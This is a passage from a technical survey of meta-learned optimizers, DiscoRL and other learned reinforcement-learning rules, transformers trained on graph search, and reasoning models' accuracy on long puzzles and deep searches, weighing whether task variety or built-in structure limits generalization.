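Celo2 led the plain optimizer by almost 44 points with ordinary meta-training, but by about one point with ELO. Most of the plain optimizer's failure therefore came from how it was meta-trained rather than from its lack of built-in structure, and it could perform well without normalized output. But the plain optimizer had imitated AdamW, so it may have learned some hand-designed structure in training. Huang and colleagues also tuned the step size for every optimizer.

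This result is hard to assign to either reading. A new training method removed most of the error with the same number of task families, as expected under the ceiling reading. But ELO also widened the range of training by including much later steps, which is closer to the scale reading.

Celo2 with ELO beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but still lost to it at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues report that their learned optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They believe large-scale meta-training is crucial for broader generalization, but lacked the compute to test this. They also suggest combining ELO with existing rules for adjusting a network's training to its size, which would add more built-in structure.

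### The missing experiment

Separating the two explanations requires changing the optimizer's structure and its training tasks independently. The existing systems cover three of the four basic combinations.

| | Few training tasks | Broad task mix |
|---|---|---|
| Less built-in structure | Plain optimizer in the ELO experiments | VeLO |
| More built-in structure | Celo2 | Not tested in these studies |

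Filling the empty cell wouldn't be enough, because the other three systems also differ in compute, training method and how they handle step size. In 2020, Metz and colleagues compared several architectures on the same tasks, and separately compared different numbers of tasks with the same architecture. A better experiment would vary the architecture and the number of tasks together.

For example, researchers could train a normalized and an unnormalized optimizer on 4, 40, 400 and 4,000 tasks, using the same meta-training method and number of outer-loop updates. They would tune the step size for both optimizers or for neither. If the unnormalized optimizer caught up as tasks were added, structure would substitute for variety, as the scale reading suggests. If its error leveled off above the other's, that would favor the ceiling reading.

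The experiment should also vary the size of the practice networks separately from the number of tasks. Practicing on thousands of small networks may not prepare an optimizer for large ones, just as training on thousands of linear functions from a narrow cap never made up for the missing part of the sphere. Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by practicing on networks with up to 100,000 parameters and testing on networks with 100 million. They could then raise the upper limit on practice networks and measure whether the error on the 100-million-parameter networks falls.

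Each combination of design and task count would need several runs. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) found that performance on held-out tasks varied a lot during meta-training and seemed to depend more on the details of that training than on the optimizer's architecture. With three runs per combination, the two designs and four task counts would need 24 runs. At six GPU-hours each, roughly what Celo2 with ELO required, the total would be 144 GPU-hours, though larger practice networks would need more. A related project, DiscoRL, has tested the effect of breadth more directly by learning a reinforcement learning rule from a growing set of games.

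## DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered from a growing set of games

A learned optimizer like Celo2 uses the gradient of an error to compute changes to a network's parameters. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, someone first has to decide which error to reduce. A video game shows players when their score goes up, but not which move they should have made ten seconds earlier. Researchers have spent decades writing rules that turn rewards into something a network can learn from.

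In the *Nature* article *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a network to serve as a learning rule, which they called DiscoRL. It beat the published hand-designed rules on Atari video games, and it got better at training agents on unfamiliar games as they added more games to its training. This is some of the best evidence for the scale reading, although the kind of game and several hand-designed parts also mattered a great deal.

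### A network that sets the targets

DiscoRL trains a large population of agents, each playing its own game. An agent's network takes in the screen and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible action. It also outputs two sets of numbers, y and z, with no assigned meaning. The numbers in y depend only on the current situation, while those in z also depend on the action being considered. The network also makes two predictions that the researchers chose, the action value, which estimates the future reward that would follow each action, and an extra prediction about the policy.

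The learning rule is a second network, the meta-network, which all the agents share. It reads a short stretch of an agent's play from the last step back to the first, so that later rewards and predictions can affect the targets for earlier steps. For each step, it outputs a target for the policy, for y and for z. The agent then changes its parameters θ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

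where the hats mark the targets, D measures how far an output is from its target, and the last term trains the two hand-chosen predictions. The meta-network is fairly small. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, a port of the version that Google DeepMind released, puts it at 754,778 parameters.

At first the meta-network has random parameters, so its targets are useless. To improve it, the outer loop lets each agent make 20 updates, measures the reward the agent then earns, and works backwards through the updates to find how each of the meta-network's parameters η affected that reward:

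$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta\theta)(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big]$$

The first factor is how a change to the rule would have changed the agent, and the second is how that change would have affected the agent's reward J. The outer loop averages their product over all the agents and adjusts the rule.

An agent's lifetime lasts tens of millions of steps, so 20 updates cover only a tiny part of it. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients (2022)* explains that researchers usually cut the calculation to a short window because a full lifetime takes too much memory and gives a very rugged function to optimize, but that the cut biases the result. For example, if a rule made agents explore widely, which lowered their reward for 100 updates and then raised it for the rest of their lifetimes, a 20-update window would capture only the drop in reward.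 Adding games wouldn't remove this bias, so any failure it caused would fit the ceiling reading.

### From 57 games to 103 environments

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents that learned from scratch with this rule reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the same games. This measure scales each game's score so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1, then averages the middle half of the scores. If random play earned 100 points in a game and a human earned 1,100, a score of 13.86 would be 13,960 points. Because the measure drops the lowest quarter of scores, agents could fail completely on a dozen games and still get this result.

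The more important tests used games outside the training set. The researchers froze Disco57 and used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, where it beat the published methods they compared it with. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the hand-written subtasks that some entrants used.

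Disco103 added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, to the training set, bringing the total to 103 environments. It performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark shown. The improvement on ProcGen and DMLab-30 is unsurprising because it had trained on them. The evidence about held-out games comes from Crafter, NetHack, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents reached human level on Crafter.

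However, Disco103 also had more compute. Its discovery ran for 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, compared with 64 hours on 1,024 cores for Disco57, so it used 1.9 times as many core-hours for 1.8 times as many environments. The number of agents also rose from 128 to 206. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra training, though the scale reading includes both.

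### Whether the curve bends

Oh and colleagues also varied the number of Atari games used for discovery and tested each resulting rule on ProcGen. Performance rose with the number of games. Because none of the rules had trained on ProcGen, this experiment comes close to measuring E(N), the error on held-out families after training on N tasks. It is unusual because each added task is a different game rather than another level of the same one.

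The curve gives no good reason to expect a ceiling, but it's too short to rule one out, since going from one game to 57 is less than a hundredfold increase. As with the tabular models, even a clear bend might just mean that the rule was close to the best possible, because nobody knows how well the best rule could do on ProcGen with a given amount of play.

Extending the curve would require more games, and the supply of good ones is limited. Discovery took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total for Disco57. That is only about three ordinary 200-million-step training runs per game, which is little effort compared with years of research by people, but thousands of games would take a lot of compute.

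### Why the kind of game matters

When Oh and colleagues replaced the 57 Atari games with 57 grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a small board collecting objects, the resulting rule was much weaker. Both sets had the same number of environments, so number alone can't explain DiscoRL's success. Part of the gap may be because a rule discovered on Atari should work best on similar games. But grid worlds also pose fewer of the problems a learning rule has to solve, such as recognizing that two slightly different screens call for the same move.

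A learning rule discovered in simple environments can still work in more complex ones. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers discovered a rule called LPG using at most 15 toy environments (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Ten of these were grid worlds, and most of the 15 had few enough possible situations to list in a table. Agents trained with LPG beat human players on 14 Atari games. Transfer improved as the researchers added environments, and it improved significantly when they included a kind in which the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. They suggested that a small, carefully chosen set might capture the important challenges of reinforcement learning. If so, a graph of performance against the number of environments would depend heavily on the order in which they were added.

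Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to overcome the shortage of games by generating them. In each game, a random neural network determines how a list of 32 numbers changes when the agent picks one of four actions, and other random networks set the rewards. Gaspard kept only games in which an ordinary learner did better than simple patterns of action, chose 16 of them, and ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure for 225 million steps, about 1/150 of the number Disco57 needed.

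Gaspard compared the resulting rule with DQN, a well-known hand-designed method from 2015. On four new games from the same generator, the rule closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN. It did much worse on six games designed by people, as the table shows. In the table, 0 is the score of agents trained with a random rule and 100 is DQN's score. The table also includes Disco103, which Gaspard tested the same way.

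| Game | GREMLIN's rule | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 65 | 96 |
| LunarLander | 62 | 75 |
| Breakout | 27 | 2 |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 47 |
| Qbert | 49 | 287 |
| Seaquest | 37 | 117 |

GREMLIN's rule averages 43 on these games. As with the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, success on new members of a known family predicted success on other families poorly. Gaspard thinks the shortfall could come from too little variety, too little meta-training or both, and one discovery run isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

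### Familiar games in an unfamiliar form

Oddly, Disco103 did hardly better than a random rule on Breakout, which was one of its training games, but almost matched DQN on Acrobot, which was not. In Acrobot, the player swings a jointed pendulum upwards.

Unlike the agents in DiscoRL's training, Gaspard's read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, were much smaller, and learned for only 4 million steps. With more steps, Disco103 might have caught up on Breakout. But the result suggests that a learning rule's "task" includes the network that is learning, the form of its input and the time available, as well as the game. Training on 57 Atari games with similar agents covers little of that variety. However, Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL did generalize to agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in discovery.

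*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, although Disco103's own training had involved one agent at a time. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, these agents scored 9.96 on average with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed method, averaged 2.99 with unfamiliar partners, down from 18.49 with the partner they had trained with.

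The results were less encouraging in a short navigation task. The team's score rose by 1.07, but when Luo and Li paired the Disco103 agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. The improvement had come from the partner, or from behavior that worked only for that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on this task too.

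### What people built in

The best rule discovered at the scale of Disco57 still relied on people to supply part of it. The researchers defined two predictions by hand, and removing one of them, the action value, made the rule much worse. The action value is a kind of value function, and experience from 57 games didn't replace it. Discovery can produce something similar to a value function, as LPG showed in 2020. LPG also did better than a version that learned only how to use a ready-made one.

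Two restrictions on the meta-network probably matter more for transfer. First, it receives only the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal that the game has ended, not the raw screen. It therefore can't learn that a white dot in Pong is a ball, and it can work with any kind of screen. Second, it uses the same weights for every action, so it treats "left" and "fire" alike until the agent's experience distinguishes them. Oh and colleagues say these restrictions allow the rule to train agents in unfamiliar environments.

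Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use two slot machines to explain why a learning rule that treats all actions alike can generalize better. If the first machine pays more in every training task, an unrestricted network will learn to pick it and ignore the payouts. That is the best policy for the training tasks, but it is useless if someone swaps the machines. A rule that treats all actions alike can't store a preference for the first machine, so it has to learn from the payouts. When Kirsch and colleagues built this symmetry into a recurrent network, it generalized better to shuffled actions, shuffled observations and new tasks.

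Variety could in principle teach the same lesson if the machines were shuffled during training. But Atari games have up to 18 actions, which can appear in 6.4 quadrillion different orders. A rule that uses the same weights for every action handles all these orders without training on them. An unrestricted rule could still learn the symmetry from a small sample of orders, as the transformers trained on scrambled images did with labels, so the number of orders doesn't show that it would hit a ceiling. But because people built the symmetry into DiscoRL, its curve shows how much variety helps after a large source of failure has been removed.

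*Paper Notes (2026)*, a commentary on the *Nature* article, adds that people also designed the agents' architecture, the form of the update and the discovery procedure, and that the evidence comes mainly from games with a fixed list of actions. DiscoRL is largely untested on robots, which have to choose how strongly to push as well as where.

### Rules written by language models

A learning rule can also be a few lines of code, which a language model can write. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with black-box meta-learning on several parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. In black-box meta-learning, as in DiscoRL, the learned part is a neural network that the outer loop adjusts. In the language-model approach, OpenAI's o3-mini started from a hand-designed algorithm, proposed new code, received the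 code's score and tried again.

The language model's code for limiting how far a policy can move in one update did worse than the network on the training environments but better on new ones. With a recurrent learned optimizer, the network again did well in training but overfitted, while the language model's best proposal, which was very similar to Adam, transferred better. But for a simpler, non-recurrent optimizer that used about 20 inputs, the language model failed badly and the network worked. The researchers conclude that black-box learning is the most scalable approach for rules with many inputs. They couldn't test the language model on LPG, DiscoRL's forerunner, because no hand-designed algorithm was close enough to start from.

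These comparisons favor the language model in one respect, because the researchers tuned its algorithms' settings for each test environment. They also meta-trained each network only once. Still, it makes sense that the code transferred well, because a few lines can hold little information about particular games. The code also used Adam, which people already knew from experience, before the experiment began, to work on a huge range of problems.

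Newer systems do better but raise the same question. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite three standard algorithms, and the results improved on the starting version in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. They mostly evolved a separate program for each task, though some of the programs transferred to other tasks. Much of the gain came from weak starting versions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the score rose from 5,094 to 9,054, but an existing open-source version of the same algorithm already scored 11,002. When they started from open-source versions, the median gain was 2.6 percent.

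*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of variety on the language models themselves. An agent was given instructions for designing algorithms, and a second model revised the instructions 30 times after seeing the results. The revisions either all used one task or were spread over 5, 10 or 30 tasks, so variety grew while the number of revisions stayed the same. On held-out areas of machine learning, the agent's Elo rating rose from 983 with one task to 994 with 5, 1,000 with 10 and 1,024 with 30. This separates variety from the amount of training better than the comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 does. But the 30-task agent would be expected to win only about 56 percent of comparisons with the one-task agent, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. In a separate test of three open models, including the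 one used here, none matched the standard hand-designed algorithms overall.

### A learning rule as one part of a search

A whole DiscoRL training run comes close to general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. Given a game and a way of scoring it, the run produces an agent that plays well. If the scoring changes, the same rule will train an agent for the new goal, so it is retargetable.

The rule is only one part of that process. Like a learned optimizer, it determines which way to go next, while the agent tries things out by playing. On Atari, this takes 200 million steps, or at least 38 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. An agent in training finds out that a move is bad mostly by making it, whereas someone planning a trip to the grocery store can reject a bad route without driving it. Learning this way is no use when mistakes are serious or there is only one attempt.

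Sokoban gives the most interesting evidence that the trained agents might be able to plan. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a player has to think several moves ahead. Agents trained with Disco103 performed nearly as well as MuZero, which explicitly searches through future moves using a learned model of the game. They may have learned to look ahead inside their networks, as Leela Chess Zero seems to, or they may have learned to recognize hopeless positions.

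The discovered predictions, y and z, don't settle this. They often spike before a large reward, and they contain information about how random the agent's later choices will be. The meta-network also relies on later predictions to set earlier targets. But an agent can predict a reward without being able to work out a new way to get it. A better test would be to freeze a trained agent and give it Sokoban puzzles that need longer chains of moves than any it practiced on. If it could solve them only after more training, the way the system learns would be general, but the way it plans would not.

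## Transformers trained to search graphs

A short program can generate endless graph-search problems that require any chosen amount of lookahead, whereas it is difficult to grade Sokoban puzzles by how far ahead a player must plan. In December 2024, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a continuous supply of these graph problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the transformers' failures. The transformers learned a search algorithm, but they learned it less often as the graphs got bigger, and larger transformers did no better. Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that a different architecture or training method could remove part of the difficulty. Large language models also fail beyond a certain depth, though that depth varies greatly with how the problem is presented.

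### Why the training problems had to be balanced

Each graph consists of numbered points, and the transformer has to name the next point on the way to the goal. Random graphs rarely require a long lookahead. When Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer on random graphs of up to 41 points, it was unreliable on problems that required a lookahead of five, although its training had included some.

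The second generator chooses the lookahead first, so every value comes up equally often. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, then adds other branches at least as long, so the transformer can't rule out a branch because it ends early. This would still leave shortcuts, because the start would be the only point with nothing leading into it, and every other point would have exactly one connection leading in, so a solver could trace the path back from the goal without choosing between connections. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start and extra points with random connections, and shuffles the numbering.

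A six-layer transformer trained on these balanced problems was close to perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the maximum possible with 41 points. It also solved the random graphs and star-shaped graphs, in which separate chains spread out from the start. A transformer trained only on star-shaped graphs did less well on random ones. All these transformers had as much data as they could use, so the differences came from what the data contained.

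Another transformer, trained on balanced problems with lookaheads of 12 or less, could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher. Six layers are enough for a lookahead of 20, so the limit came from the range of the training problems. This favors the scale reading and resembles the results on linear functions, where a failure disappeared once training covered a wider region. Still, two extra steps is less than one would expect from a network that has learned to search.

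### How the horizon doubles

Saparov and colleagues call the learned algorithm exponential path-merging. For each point in the graph, the transformer records which other points are reachable from it. Each layer extends a point's record by adding the record of one of the farthest points already in it.

Suppose two branches of eight steps leave the start. One runs from a1 to the goal, a8, and the other from b1 to b8. The transformer has to determine whether a1 or b1 leads to the goal. If every record initially covers one step, the record for a1 grows as follows.

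| Merges | Record copied from | Farthest point in a1's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | a2 |
| 1 | a2 | a3 |
| 2 | a3 | a5 |
| 3 | a5 | a8 (the goal) |

By the second merge, a3's record already extends to a5, so a1 gains two steps. The record for b1 ends at b8 and doesn't include the goal, so the right answer is a1. Adding one step per layer would have taken six merges instead of three, and the difference grows quickly, since ten merges can cover 1,024 steps.

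The team found this algorithm by altering attention weights and parts of the input one at a time on 2,000 problems and measuring which changes affected the answer. Path-merging explained almost all of the trained transformers' answers, and the same method did not find it in an untrained transformer. They note that the trained transformers could also be using other algorithms or heuristics.

The result weakens the objection that transformers can't search efficiently because they lack loops. A standard transformer must learn the merging routine separately in each layer, but it needs few layers if each one doubles how far ahead it can search.

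Path-merging also helps explain the failure beyond a lookahead of 14. The trained transformers often copied a smaller record than the largest one available, so the horizon grew by less than it could have. They had more layers than their training problems required, so they could solve those problems without using each layer fully.

### Bigger graphs and bigger models

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of increasing size. For each size, they did 14 runs with different random initial weights, using 236 million problems per run. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the training problems. As the maximum graph size grew, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero.

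These transformers never mastered the problems they were trained on. This is a failure of optimization rather than an out-of-distribution failure, because the architecture may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find. That fits the ceiling reading.

To test whether a larger model would find the solution more easily, the team kept the graphs at 31 points or fewer and trained transformers of widely varying sizes. The larger ones reached a plateau in the error sooner, but size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to get past it. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because there were four runs per size and the results differed greatly between runs. A more modern way of encoding positions didn't change the pattern, and neither did writing the connections as English sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus."

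Writing out intermediate steps helped less than one might expect. In one version, the transformer wrote out a depth-first search, naming points in the order it visited them. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 points, larger transformers needed fewer examples but more total compute. In another version, the transformer first chose a visited point with an unexplored neighbor, then named the neighbor. Larger transformers did not learn this more easily.

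A simple change to the training data, inserting random blanks between the visited points, taught one transformer to backtrack over longer distances than it had seen in training. The change did not help with bigger graphs.

The paper concludes that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small transformers, and the paper allows that search might emerge in much larger models. The fixed number of training problems also limits the conclusion, because on the scrambled images, some transformers that had seemed stuck on a plateau eventually left it. The paper also suggests starting with easier problems or using a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, and researchers analyzed both approaches in 2026.

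### What depth allows and what training finds

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi proved that added depth really can double the horizon. For any number of layers k from three upwards, they construct a transformer that can check whether a neighboring point leads to the goal within a horizon of

$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

steps. Six layers give a horizon of nine and 13 layers give 1,025. The trained six-layer transformers of Saparov and colleagues managed 20, so the formula is a guarantee for one particular design, and other designs can do better.

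This is encouraging for scaling, since a model needs only one more layer to look roughly twice as far. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. They presumably existed for Saparov and colleagues' larger transformers too, and were still hard to find through training.

A transformer that writes out its search doesn't need to look far ahead, because it can try a branch and return if the branch fails. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough to do this. The first layer links each point to the one before it. In the second, one part of the attention mechanism gives a high score to unvisited neighbors of the current point, and another gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the transformer backs up only when it has no unvisited neighbor to move to. A single layer can also do this in principle, but it must carry far more information to the output. In a dense graph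 of N points, the amount grows with N², compared with N log N for two layers.

They also prove that gradient descent can find this two-layer method from a very narrow training set. In every training graph, a central point leads to several dead ends, and only the numbering changes. The trained transformer still learns to do depth-first search on any directed graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs.

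Training on one well-chosen graph shape was thus enough, without great variety. However, Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer and much of the second by hand, and training adjusted only the matrices that determine which items the second layer attends to. The proof also requires a fixed number of points and a symmetrical arrangement of starting weights. The result is therefore evidence for the value of built-in structure and carefully chosen data rather than scale. It does not show whether an ordinary transformer starting from random weights would learn the same thing.

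### Learning to back up from shallow trees

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) studies an agent that explores a tree that isn't included in its input. At each point, the agent is told only whether it has reached the goal, a dead end or a place where the tree branches. It can go down a branch or back up, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The attempt ends if it repeats a move from the same point.

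Training on one-level trees teaches the agent to avoid repeating a branch and to back up from a dead end. On deeper trees, the agent must also leave a point and try elsewhere once all the branches below it have failed. A one-level tree never requires this, because one of the branches below the root always contains the goal. The proof shows that after one-level training, the chance of success shrinks by a factor of about k with each added level, where k is the number of branches at each point.

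Training on two-level trees teaches the agent the step that one-level trees leave out. The agent then succeeds almost every time on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum. Training on more one-level trees would never have achieved this. The result is one of the clearest cases of a network learning a method that works on problems deeper than any it trained on. For the scale reading, this means that a new task helps most when it requires a step missing from the existing tasks.

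The proof depends on a heavily simplified transformer whose two attention heads already have convenient inputs. Every point in the tree has either k branches or none, and the second stage of training adjusts only one set of weights. The amount of second-stage training in the proof grows by a factor of k for each level added to the maximum depth, because small errors accumulate over a longer search. With three branches, a guarantee for ten levels would need 729 times as much second-stage training as one for four levels. In their experiment, Tong Yang and colleagues tested trees with three branches and up to four levels.

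The agent can also learn which branches to try first. If the goal is more often down some branches than others and later rewards count for slightly less, the best policy is to explore the most likely branches first. In an experiment, the agent learned this policy through training. It had therefore learned a simple heuristic as well as a search method, but the heuristic depends on where the goals were in training.

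### Looped transformers and false connections

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. A user can run it for more loops on a harder problem, so its depth isn't fixed when training ends. In October 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues examined the limits of this approach in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. Their models had to determine which pairs of points in a graph are connected by a path.

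In one example, a transformer block was trained with three loops on separate chains of four points, then tested on two separate chains of 16 points. It answered perfectly with six loops. With too few loops, it missed connections between distant points, and with too many, it falsely reported connections between the two chains.

The state of their simplified transformer after t loops is

$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\big(P^{3^t}-E\big)$$

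Here P spreads information one step through the graph, and E is a matrix in which every pair of points is equally connected. Each loop triples the number of steps the information has traveled, so three loops cover 27 steps and six cover 729. The number γ controls how much of the graph's structure remains.

Extra loops would do no harm if γ were exactly 1. But information hasn't fully spread by the last loop used in training, and training can reduce the resulting error by setting γ slightly below 1. Further loops then compound this bias. If γ were 0.99, for example, the factor in front of the graph's structure would be 0.88 after three loops, but only 0.026 after six. Eventually this factor becomes so small that separate parts of the graph look connected.

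Training with more loops pushes γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work. Huitao Yang and colleagues prove that a user can choose a loop count from the training problems alone and solve every test graph up to a certain difficulty, which can be well above that of the training graphs. But training with more loops can be hard to optimize. From one set of starting weights, transformers with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight stalled. Starting with γ closer to 1 largely solved this problem.

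Looping changes the architecture and removes a fixed limit, which fits the ceiling reading. The looped model still has a limit, but it rises as training gets deeper, so scale matters again. The theory assumes simplified attention, a symmetrical starting point and, in effect, unlimited training data. It also requires the training and test graphs to have the same total number of points, although the connected parts can be larger in testing.

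Adding harder graphs to the training set doesn't always help. Huitao Yang and colleagues cite a July 2026 result by Ye and colleagues about a simplified transformer with L layers, which can handle graphs whose most distant connected points are up to 3^L steps apart. Training finds the general algorithm only if most training graphs are within that range. A laboratory that widened the range of problems without adding layers to the model could therefore end up with a worse searcher.

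### Puzzles that grow longer

The transformers in these studies are tiny, so their failures may be weak evidence about large language models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. They gave several of these models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, puzzles of increasing size.

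One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit.

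One of several critics, Lawsen, argued that the models ran out of space to write their answers. Shojaee and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that the Tower of Hanoi failures begin at seven or eight disks, well before the models run out of space, and that with eight disks the first mistake typically comes around move 40. They removed towers of more than 12 disks. They also removed river crossings with six or more pairs, which are impossible with the three-person boat they had specified.

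Another objection is that small mistakes accumulate. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time will complete 31 moves in about 73 percent of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8 percent, even though it is no worse at any individual move. To rule this out, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next word instead of picking partly at random. It then failed slightly sooner. But a model can still make mistakes without this randomness.

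Accumulating mistakes can't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have trained on few of them. That explanation supports the scale reading, even though Shojaee and colleagues also write of fundamental barriers.

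*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 reply that revisits two of the puzzles, suggests a less dramatic explanation for the drop in written working. The models may have reduced their effort because they implicitly recognized that they couldn't finish.

The Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence about search because a simple rule determines every move, so someone who knows the rule doesn't need to search. Giving the models the solution method did not help them, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately. Shojaee and colleagues also deliberately ruled out code, although a model that can write a search program might avoid this problem.

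### Longer searches in graphs and text

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (October 2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues returned to graph search, partly because the number of steps grows much more slowly than in the Tower of Hanoi. On an existing graph benchmark, o3-mini scored 99 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96 percent, but the benchmark's average lookahead was below two. The team generated new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start.

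Accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or sooner with more branches. The team tested the larger o3 model at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found a correct path 10 percent of the time with two branches and never with more. When the same graphs appeared as lists of facts in English, the reasoning models began to fail at much shorter lookaheads, between about 10 and 64. They rarely ran out of space, so Lawsen's objection doesn't apply here.

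The team read DeepSeek-R1's working for 20 hard problems where it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a connection that was in the prompt, then continued sensibly along the wrong branch. Models also failed on very long chains with no branches, which require no search, but they were nearly perfect on these chains when the prompt listed the connections in order. Much of the collapse may therefore come from trouble finding the right connection in a long, shuffled list.

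How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. In two collections of real-world graphs, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so models could handle most searches. This matters more for mathematical proofs. In the set that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined, half had more than 16 lines and a quarter more than 32, though a line of proof is only roughly equivalent to a step of lookahead.

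On some problems, written reasoning helps large language models much more than it helped the small transformers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (May 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave models a list of equalities between up to 144 variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. DeepSeek-V3.2 got more than 90 percent of questions wrong at its worst setting without written reasoning, but only about 1 percent wrong with it. GPT-5 mini also got about 1 percent wrong with reasoning.

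Zheng and colleagues emphasize that DeepSeek-R1's error rate grows exponentially with depth, from 0.04 percent at three steps to 0.78 percent at seven. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to chance by about 13 steps. But Rameshkumar and colleagues found that accuracy on graph paths held up at far greater lookaheads, so the exponential trend probably doesn't continue.

Larger models also do better, but their accuracy still falls as the graphs grow. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, from February 2026, reports results for two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. On exploration problems with 31 to 50 points, the 120-billion-parameter version scored 78 percent and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 50 percent. On problems with 121 to 160 points, they scored 19 and 10 percent.

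Newer models still failed at long chains of deduction in October 2026. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tested models on yes-or-no questions that require a series of logical steps. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to 16 steps, then declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to 12 steps but was close to chance at 22.

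*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested models on citations between real scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. A model had to read a long text containing the papers' reference lists and determine whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. As in the balanced graphs of 2024, the text included decoy paths as long as the true one. When the true path ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Asking for more reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching too early, even though the text contains every fact they need.

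In 2025, models could handle lookaheads near 100 when the test used bare lists of numbered connections. In late 2026 they failed at 16, but that test buried the connections in long documents, so the results don't show that models got worse. These tests also can't show whether a model lacks a general search method or has one that it applies unreliably, because developers don't publish how deep the problems in training were.

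Further training could distinguish between these explanations. Rameshkumar and colleagues propose training models on deeper graph problems and checking whether they also improve on proofs in English. An equally useful test would be to train copies of one model on lookaheads of up to 50, 100 and 200, and measure how far beyond its training range each copy could search. If this margin grew with the training range, that would suggest the model was learning a general method. If it stayed at a couple of steps, as it did for the small transformer trained up to 12, a laboratory could make the model search deeper only by training it on every depth it needed.

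## Agents trained to improve over repeated attempts at unfamiliar tasks

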